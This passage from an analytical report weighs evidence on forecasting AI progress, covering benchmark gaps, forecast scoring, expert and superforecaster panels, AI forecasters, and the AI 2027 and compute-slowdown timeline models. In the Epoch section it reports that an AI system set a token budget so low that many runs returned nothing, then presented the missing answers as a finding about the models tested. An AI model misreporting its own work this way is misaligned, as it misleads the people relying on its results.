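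Fable 5 set that record, though it scores 65 percent or more on both versions of GDPval. Some of the difference comes from the type of work, since few office jobs involve 3D animation. The best model scores just 12 percent on *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark of difficult professional work such as chip design. If a panel says AI can do "65 percent" or "12 percent" of professional work, the figure depends mostly on which test it chose.

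A fairly high score can still mean failure, as Epoch AI found when it tested models on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models met 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch sets for its staff, but a manager would have rejected their work or sent it back for changes on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token budget so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models under test. The sample is small, with only 11 tasks. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and has since partly automated that step.

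### Three explanations for the gap

High scores may not lead to better work for three main reasons, each with different consequences for a forecast. If tests overstate ability, a panel should discount the scores. If people and organizations are slow to adapt, the benefits will keep growing for years even if models stop improving. If the trials used outdated models, the gap between scores and work may already have closed.

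METR's study with maintainers is the most direct evidence that automatic tests overstate AI ability. The maintainers judged the same fixes that had passed the tests, so slow users and old models cannot explain the difference between the maintainers' judgments and the test results.

Researchers could test for slow adaptation by keeping the model the same and giving some people more training or practice. The existing evidence is thin. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement during the programmers' first 30 to 50 hours with the AI code editor, and laboratory participants who used AI more were not significantly more successful. But companies may take years to reorganize their work around a new technology, as they did with electricity. Business use is still changing. OpenAI found, according to Newsroom America, that weekly requests to its frontier models per active business user rose 3.5-fold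 between April and November 2026, though more requests do not necessarily mean better work.

Any slow study risks reporting on models that are already outdated. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February. During those six months, the longest time horizon METR had measured more than tripled. METR's returning programmers went from being slower with AI to probably being faster, which is consistent with newer models being more useful. But they also had months more practice by then, and they chose which tasks to submit.

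A trial with four groups could separate the effect of practice from the effect of better models. Two groups would use an older model and two a newer one, and one group in each pair would get thorough training. All four groups would need to do the same fixed tasks. If the newer model helps even untrained people, the earlier trials were probably out of date. If training helps people who use the older model, slow adaptation was part of the problem. If neither helps much and independent reviewers also reject the models' unaided work, the benchmark probably overstates the models' ability.

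### What a panel can say in the meantime

A panel can already say that AI is getting better at real work, because success on the Remote Labor Index has risen along with benchmark scores. It can also warn that a benchmark score is usually a poor estimate of the share of real work that AI can do alone. It should not use the 2025 slowdown as evidence about today's programmers.

A panel could also forecast a measure of real work directly, such as the best success rate on the same 240 freelance projects in July 2027. The forecast should be a range because, if those projects are treated as a random sample of freelance work, a result of 16 percent would have a margin of sampling error of almost five points either way.

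For biological risks, the most AI might help a user matters more than how much it helps on average. Based on the laboratory trial's pooled estimate, mid-2025 models are unlikely to have raised a beginner's success rate on a typical task by more than a factor of 2.6. This is a useful baseline, but it sets no upper limit for newer models or better-trained users.

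## Asking experts and forecasters, and scoring their answers

The biology experts who overestimated how much AI would help laboratory novices had made numerical predictions, so anyone could see how far off they were. Several organizations now collect such predictions about AI and score them once the results are known. They ask AI specialists, members of the public, and superforecasters, people with proven records in forecasting contests.

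### What makes a question scorable

A scorable question has a named measure, a date and a rule for settling it, and forecasters answer it with a probability or a range. For example, the forecasting website Metaculus asked in *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (2023) whether AI would solve one of six famous mathematics problems before July 2025. The 87 forecasters gave this a 0.1 percent chance, and the answer was no.

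The rule for settling a question matters most when events take a form that nobody expected. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave even odds that it would happen by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that the suspension did not count because the models had already been released. That follows the question's wording, but a reader who only wanted to know whether governments would intervene might have counted the suspension.

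A measure can also be discontinued before the date arrives. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a betting market that copies one of the institute's questions, relies on a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. If there is no new edition, a panel of experts can choose a similar study.

Some important questions have no agreed measure. For these, the institute sometimes asks its panelists to forecast how the panel itself will later vote on what happened. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal points out that a forecast of a vote is easy to mistake for a forecast of AI progress. Suppose a panelist is certain that progress will be moderate but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The panelist should answer 20 percent, which a reader could misread as a 20 percent chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected its wording but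 maintained that its main findings were unaffected.

Small differences in definition can also change forecasts by decades. Sarma and colleagues describe a survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while their median date for the full automation of labor was 2116.

### The Brier score

The usual grade for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, the same squared gap between prediction and result that Nguyen and Fithian used to compare curves:

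Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. A 50 percent forecast always scores 0.25.

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 2 percent chance and another gives it 20 percent. If it happens, they score 0.96 and 0.64. Both did badly, but the first did much worse. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.0004 and 0.04, which puts the first slightly ahead. Over many similar events, 20 percent is the better answer if more than 11 percent of them happen. We can't tell from a single event who had the better judgment, since things with a 2 percent chance do sometimes happen.

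The Metaculus forecasters scored almost exactly zero, but someone who had said 5 percent would have scored 0.0025, hardly any worse. In the next forecast on the subject, made in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem that year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). In September, OpenAI published its AI's solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. If that counts as a yes, the forecast scores 0.90, far worse than the earlier one.

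For a quantity such as a benchmark score, forecasters usually give a median and a range. If they give each range an 80 percent chance of containing the result, about four in five ranges should contain it. Ranges that always contain the result are also badly calibrated, because they are too wide.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The organizers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts because they wanted to see whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds.

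The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* grades the 38 questions, out of 172, that had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, a summary, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
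|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were closer on all four. If the Olympiad forecast is scored as a yes-or-no question, the experts get a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters get 0.95. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that the AI systems all failed the hardest Olympiad problem in 2025, and that several of them got perfect scores a year later.

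Over all the questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

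Individual participants also did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The no-change rule would have failed on the AI benchmarks, but many other questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

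In the tournament, people's accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risks up to 2100. This gives little support for a government plan to find the most accurate forecasters and then ask them about the distant future.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's newer project, LEAP, surveys the same people every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 think tank researchers), as well as 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* page records a recommended grant of $1,071,000 from the foundation's program on risks from advanced AI.

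Repeated surveys show when people change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares forecasts made in summer 2025 and spring 2026 of AI's impact by 2040. The forecasts use a scale that runs up to 10, on which 7 means a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's barely changed.

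The experts disagree a great deal. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in forecasts to differences between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. A panel's median therefore depends heavily on who is on it.

Most of LEAP's questions run to the end of 2026 or later, so few have formally closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several forecasts with what has happened since, including Todd's own as a panelist. Together with the institute's posts, this gives the following results:

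| Question | Median forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours assisted by AI, 2025 | Experts: 4% | 5.7% |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, 2026 | Experts: 14% | At least 33% |
| METR's longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5; public: 3 | 3.1 hours in May |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

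Only the first has reached its date. The programming result also depends on very few problems, only 15 according to a reader's comment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The experts had in effect predicted that the best model would solve two problems, and it solved five. Todd gives a best score of 53 percent for the end of 2025, and the two figures may differ because the site changes its problems.

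Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32 percent for the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel forecast. The best score had reached 94 percent by September.

These misses are real, but counting them before the forecasts' target dates exaggerates the pattern of underestimation. A record score can only rise, so a forecast of one can prove too low at any time, but can prove too high only once its date arrives. Any list of 2026 forecasts that events have already overtaken will therefore consist almost entirely of underestimates.

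A distant date can also make a poor forecast look good. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. The result in September gives that forecast a respectable Brier score of 0.16, even though it came 14 years before the deadline. Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7 percent, and gets a much worse score of 0.86. Scores depend on the deadline the organizers choose, so asking the same question for several dates gives a much better picture of what forecasters expect.

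### Two forecasts of METR's time horizon

Some accounts suggest that AI reached the forecast value for the 80 percent time horizon in the spring. Todd writes that most people expected three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI had reached that by April. The Forecasting Research Institute describes METR's May result for Claude Mythos Preview as "already within the range" of the expert and superforecaster medians.

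The result in May was 3 hours and 6 minutes. That passed the public's median of three hours, but it was 18 minutes short of the experts' median and 24 minutes short of the superforecasters' year-end median. AI has probably passed the superforecasters' median since then, judging by METR's November results, but METR had revised its tasks by November, and the institute may have to decide which version of the tasks counts.

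The forecasts were still cautious. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours. Growth from there to 3.5 hours by the end of December implies a doubling time of about seven months, the same as METR's original 2025 estimate. At the 131-day doubling time METR estimated in January 2026, the horizon would have reached almost six hours. The survey stayed open until 11 May, three days after METR published the new result, so some late respondents may have known about it.

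Cotra faced the same choice between trends in January, when she forecast the 50 percent horizon for the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but growth might have sped up, so she chose a median of 24. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6's result, she raised her median to more than 100 hours. The figure of about 40 hours reported in November is between her two forecasts, if it is for 50 percent success.

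Cotra is a good forecaster by the usual standards. She came third out of 421 people in a survey about AI progress in 2025. Her forecast still went from too low to apparently too high within two months because of one new model with a very uncertain score.

### AI models as forecasters

AI systems have become good at answering forecasting questions, and they can do it much more cheaply than a panel can. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. ForecastBench covers subjects such as economic data, armed conflict and share prices. The comparison relies on an extrapolation because the superforecasters last took part in 2024.

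Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, describes a more direct contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20 points.

This skill has not clearly carried over to forecasting AI progress. Leading AI forecasters and leading humans both gave the 5 percent forecast for a Millennium problem. Conditional questions, which governments often need answered, are another weakness. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions.

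Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on 4,760 advances in eight scientific fields, published between January 2024 and March 2026. The main results cover only advances published after a model's training data ended. Asked to choose the approach behind an advance from four options, GPT-5.4 was right 79 percent of the time. Asked whether a particular advance would happen by a given date, all six models did about as well as a coin toss, while always answering "no" would have been right 57 percent of the time.

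The models were also overconfident, and all of them predicted dates that were too late on average, GPT-5.4 by 9.5 months. Giving models more of the information available at the time helped but did not solve the problem.

Some of the lateness probably comes from the choice of events, because the test includes only advances that had appeared by March 2026. Suppose that ten advances are each equally likely to arrive in any year from 2025 to 2029. A well-calibrated forecaster would give 2027 as the middle date for all ten. The two that arrive in 2025 enter the test and make the forecaster look two years late. The ones that arrive in 2029 are left out, so they can't balance the error.

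The study also covers science in general and provides little evidence about AI progress. It is a good reason to check a chatbot's record before replacing a panel with it, but weak evidence that AI systems underestimate AI progress.

### Whether a panel could correct for underestimation

If forecasters always underestimate AI, a panel could simply raise its estimates. Many examples fit this pattern. Piper and a co-author found that the language models of 2022 and 2023 surprised AI researchers and superforecasters. According to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date in December 2024 of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematics problem of the Millennium Prize kind, which was 28 years too late.

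A survey of forecasts for 2025 fits the pattern much less well. The Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysis covers the 421 people in the survey where Cotra came third:

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
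| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They badly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. OpenAI's o3 came out while the survey was running and raised some of the starting scores, which made the task easier for people who answered late.

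The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings in four areas. OpenAI dropped one of them, persuasion, which left that question without an answer. The forecasters put the chances of an increase in the other three at 60, 30 and 65 percent, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasters' average Brier score was 0.26, about what they would have scored by answering 50 percent each time.

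A simple correction would not have helped with the benchmarks. Suppose a panel had learned from earlier misses to add a third to every predicted gain. The OSWorld forecast would have risen from 60 to 72 percent, which was almost exactly right, and the Cybench forecast would also have improved. But the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified (99 percent), FrontierMath (53 percent) and RE-Bench would have been worse. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the average miss would have grown from 10.1 points to 10.5.

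The people in this survey may have differed from those in the 2022 tournament. Most worked in AI or studied it, and half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Any bias a group has may come from its members' views, in which case a correction that suits superforecasters would be wrong for AI enthusiasts.

The direction of the error also depends on the question. Experts expected AI to speed up experienced programmers in early 2025, but it apparently slowed them down. They also expected too much of it in the biology laboratory. According to Todd, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. The leaders of AI companies were generally a little too optimistic. The older record is not uniformly bad either. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* credits 352 experts surveyed in 2016 with predicting the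 AI revolution that supposedly surprised everyone.

### Why a few related questions can't settle it

The four failed AI forecasts in the 2022 tournament have much in common. When developers find a better way to train language models, scores on mathematics, general knowledge and reading all tend to rise. A forecaster who didn't expect the improvement will underestimate the scores on every test.

The institute's percentages appear to be the chance each group gave to AI doing at least as well as it did. For well-calibrated forecasters, that chance is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, so as a rough benchmark it should average about 50 percent over many questions. The superforecasters averaged 9.7 percent and the experts 24.6 percent.

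If the four questions were independent, luck alone would produce an average as low as the superforecasters' about 1 time in 1,000, and one as low as the experts' about 1 time in 25. If a single unexpected improvement decided all four, the chances would be about 1 in 10 and 1 in 4. The same averages can therefore be strong evidence of bias or hardly any, depending on how closely the questions are related.

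Asking more questions of the same kind adds surprisingly little. If every pair of *n* questions has a correlation of *r*, their average is about as informative as this many independent questions:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) · *r*)

If the outcomes of the questions have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, four questions provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, and so do 40. Asking about results from different years and different kinds of work would help more than adding similar questions, because a single advance is less likely to affect all of them.

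Forecasters also learn from their mistakes, which makes a fixed correction risky. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the previous year's faster growth would last, so many of Todd's forecasts were a compromise between the old trend and the new one. By the end of the year, Todd had switched to the faster trend, and says the later forecasts were more accurate. A panel that raised those later forecasts would be correcting the same error twice.

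The evidence justifies raising the upper end of forecast ranges for benchmark scores, where most of the large misses have been, but not multiplying every forecast about AI by the same factor. A panel could choose a correction using one set of results, then test it on questions from a later year with different forecasters and measures.

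## Two models of AI progress that reach different dates

A trend line shows how fast time horizons have grown, but not when that growth will change. Two groups have built models of what drives the growth. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects AI to take over AI research, probably in 2027, and then to improve faster and faster. A second group, with one author from METR, calculates that progress will slow when growth in computing power does, which would delay some milestones by years compared with the trend.

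### From a scenario to a model

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe month by month how AI might become superintelligent during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. Co-author Eli Lifland explains in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the scenario roughly matched lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, but that it had moved later by the time they published.

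The group rebuilt the underlying model in December 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach these milestones:

- **Automated coder:** can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** can do all the company's AI research and make its human researchers obsolete.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** matches or beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
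- **Superintelligence:** is further above the best humans than they are above a typical professional, by a factor of two.

The model first extends METR's trend in time horizons. It links these horizons to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The forecasters guess how long a horizon an automated coder needs, and the model estimates when effective compute will be high enough to reach that horizon. Slower growth in chips, money or staff delays that date, while AI's help with research brings it forward.

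The second step concerns research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. Automated coders can set up experiments quickly, but the company has a limited number of chips to run them on, so faster coding helps less and less. Better taste lets the company learn more from each experiment.

In the third step, AI does all the research and each improvement helps produce the next. But new ideas get harder to find. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger.

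Suppose AI's boost to research takes six months to double. If each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, as in the original AI 2027 model, the next two take 4.2 and 2.9 months, and any number of doublings fits into 20 months, although the newer model sets an upper limit on ability. If each takes 1.2 times as long, the fifth doubling takes more than a year. With Lifland's settings in December 2025, the newer model's central estimate for this multiplier was 1.2 if taste alone improved, but doublings got faster in 38 percent of the simulations.

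### What the forecasters have to guess

Some of the model's inputs come from data, but the required time horizon and the shape of the curve leading to it are guesses. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's version predicted an automated coder in about 2029 if each doubling of the horizon was easier than the last, and in 2034 if all doublings were equally hard.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses". Perhaps no finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

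Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the date is spring 2028. If the uplift was 1.2, the upper figure the AI Futures Project takes from METR's second trial with programmers, the date moves to spring 2029. If the uplift was 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, and the doubling time was 3.5 months, the date is spring 2027.

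The group also extrapolated AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the forecasters chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, so the agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be.

### Why the dates moved

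The forecasts have moved both later and earlier:

| Published | Forecast | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder in January 2027 | First model |
| December 2025 | Superhuman coder in December 2031 | Less help from AI before it automates coding; slower growth in compute and staff |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028, not late 2029 | Faster growth in time horizons; a lower required horizon |
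| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

The rows are not fully comparable. The first two are model results using Lifland's central settings, the third is Kokotajlo's personal median, and the last is the view of all the update's authors. A superhuman coder is also somewhat more capable than an automated coder.

The five-year delay in December came mostly from changes to the model rather than new evidence. The old version left out diminishing returns to research, and a bug exaggerated how much AI would help along the way. Correcting how the model treats AI's help accounted for about two of the five years.

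Judgment also played a part in the April change, explained in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, this cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. The biggest influence was METR's study of Anthropic, from which they inferred that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

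They then kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7, which gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. When a model gives a result less than a 4 percent chance, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Filtering the simulations assumes that the measurement is right and that the few that remain are a good guide to what happens next. But METR's own estimate of the overall speed-up varied widely between analyses. Lifland and colleagues call their search for the model's mistakes highly preliminary.

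In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He agrees that forecasts should move earlier but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

All the November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The group adopted this condition in August, after finding that its members had made different assumptions.

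### The group's grades for its own predictions

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) measure the speed of real progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace. In February 2026 they put progress on measurable predictions at about 65 percent. They later raised this to about 75 percent, and the August update gave a range of 70 to 90 percent.

The accuracy of the individual predictions varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best score reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The company's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted.

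METR's 80 percent time horizon was growing at 104 percent of the speed in a central run of the April 2025 model, but at only 66 percent of the speed in an erroneous, steeper curve that the group had published. The method of averaging also affects the result. Averages across categories of prediction ranged from 58 to 66 percent, while the median across individual predictions was 84 percent.

Some of the scenario's predictions had also clearly failed by August 2026. China had not, as far as the group knew, merged its AI projects into a national effort, and the leading US companies had not reached the level of security it predicted. The scenario was close in predicting that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind, as the group estimated a gap of about seven months.

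The grade for time horizons also depends on METR's tasks. Naam found that the scenario's 80 percent horizons were more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google report for their own work.

The prediction about AI's help with research is the hardest to grade. In August the group judged that this help was well behind the scenario, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. In November, using METR's study, the group put AI's effect on the pace of progress five months ahead of the scenario. The two comparisons use different measures, and AI improved in between, but such a large change in three months suggests that nobody can yet measure this effect well.

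### Many curves, few data points

The best-known criticism of the original model is by titotal, a computational physicist. titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, looks at the curve to which the forecasters gave about 40 percent of the probability. The time horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

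4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the forecasters' code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035.

titotal then drew six curves that arguably fit METR's data, if a forecaster can give plausible reasons for ignoring some of the points. They put a superhuman coder anywhere from mid-2026 to never. Events have since counted against the two fastest. Both had the 80 percent horizon passing 1.5 months of work by mid-2026, when METR's longest measured figure was about three hours. The other four curves still cover most of the possible futures, including one in which progress stops at ten hours.

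Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that titotal had found real mistakes, said they would fix most of them, and offered a $500 reward. Lifland also replaced the fixed 10 percent with a range. But both still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. Their main argument for a curve of this kind is that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, at which point its time horizon will be infinite.

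That is a good reason to expect the curve to steepen at some point, but it doesn't show when, and the model is meant to predict the date. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Mowshowitz thinks titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. Even so, the group conceded much of titotal's point when it decided in August to rely less on time horizons, because one of the reasons it gave was disagreement about the curve's shape.

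### If better algorithms also depend on compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use far fewer assumptions. They treat the time horizon *Y* as a function of training compute *C* and the efficiency of algorithms *A*:

*Y* = *F*(*A* · *C*)

If *g* stands for a growth rate, this means that

*g*_Y = *γ* · (*g*_C + *g*_A)

where *γ* is the percentage by which the horizon grows when effective compute, *A* · *C*, grows by 1 percent.

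The next question is where better algorithms come from. Whitfill and colleagues assume that they come from experiments, which need compute of their own, *E*:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − *β*) · *E*^*λ*

Here *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *λ* measures how much extra experiments help. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*. This rate can stay constant only if the numerator and denominator grow equally fast, which requires *λ* · *g*_E = *β* · *g*_A. Algorithms therefore eventually grow at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of experimental compute.

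If training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate *g*, the result is

*g*_Y = *γ* · (1 + *λ*/*β*) · *g*

The factors multiplying *g* are constant, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. A doubling time of 4.6 months becomes 9.2 months. A forecaster who assumed that algorithms would keep improving regardless of compute growth would expect a much smaller delay.

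The argument depends on *γ* being constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer this from the steady growth of compute and time horizons between 2019 and 2025. They also tested it on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but hardly in algorithms. The relationship between compute and time horizon was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, though it flattened somewhat for the largest models. They don't consider two families decisive, and they estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks.

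The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending on compute, as reported by The Information. Under that projection, growth in compute stays near its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. The forecast puts a one-month horizon at 50 percent success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent success, the one-month horizon arrives seven years later than under a simple extrapolation.

The delay is longer at 80 percent success because more of the doublings happen after the slowdown. Suppose horizons double every six months for two years and every 12 months after that. A milestone six doublings away arrives one year late, and one eight doublings away arrives two years late. If *γ* falls as compute grows, as the flattening might indicate, the delays get longer. In a version that allows for this, a one-week horizon at 50 percent success arrives seven years late instead of two.

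### Whether AI labor can replace compute

The compute model leaves out researchers, which rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without extra chips. The paper states this limitation and restricts its forecast to the period before any such singularity begins.

An appendix adds human staff to the model, using an estimate for OpenAI. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50, so the doubling time rises from 4.6 months to 8.4. Including human staff therefore changes the result little, but including AI researchers could change it completely because their number and skill grow as AI improves.

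A small extension of the appendix's formula shows how. Let *α* be the weight of labor in research, and suppose that each 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises the effective amount of research labor by *φ* percent. Even with a fixed amount of compute, progress then accelerates if

*α* · *φ* · *λ*/*β* > 1

The appendix uses 0.67 for *α* and 0.95 for *λ*/*β*, so *φ* has to be more than about 1.6 for progress to keep accelerating without new chips. Below that, progress gradually slows. The formula also assumes that labor can always partly replace compute. If every new idea needs a large experiment, adding AI researchers will only lengthen the wait for chips.

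The AI Futures Project accepts part of this argument. Its December 2025 model added experimental compute, which delayed the forecast by about a year. But the group thinks that AI with better research taste will learn more from each experiment, so it will need less compute for the same progress.

METR's study seems to favor the AI Futures Project, since METR attributed most of Anthropic's speed-up to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR did not rule out experimental compute as a cause. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In one model that Tadepalli cites, twice the usual experimental compute would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.

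Tadepalli also doubts the highest claims about how much AI helps. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made their own work up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made them even seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best AI models. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team's staff to keep frontier AI rather than return to the older GPT-5.2. By Tadepalli's calculation, this implies that AI makes their work about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Tadepalli thinks the true effect is only slightly larger.

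The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI. If so, its progress should stay at the new rate, while the AI Futures Project's model implies that it will speed up again.

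Even a superhuman AI researcher might not lead quickly to AI that beats experts in every field. Tadepalli notes that progress in other fields may need data that AI companies can't easily collect, and METR's study provides no evidence about this step.

### Whether compute growth will last

Both groups expect growth in compute to slow, so they disagree less about compute than their dates suggest. The effect of the slowdown depends on whether it comes before or after AI can do AI research. A slowdown in 2028 would be too late to prevent a superhuman AI researcher from arriving in 2027, but it would affect every later milestone if AI research still depended on human judgment by then.

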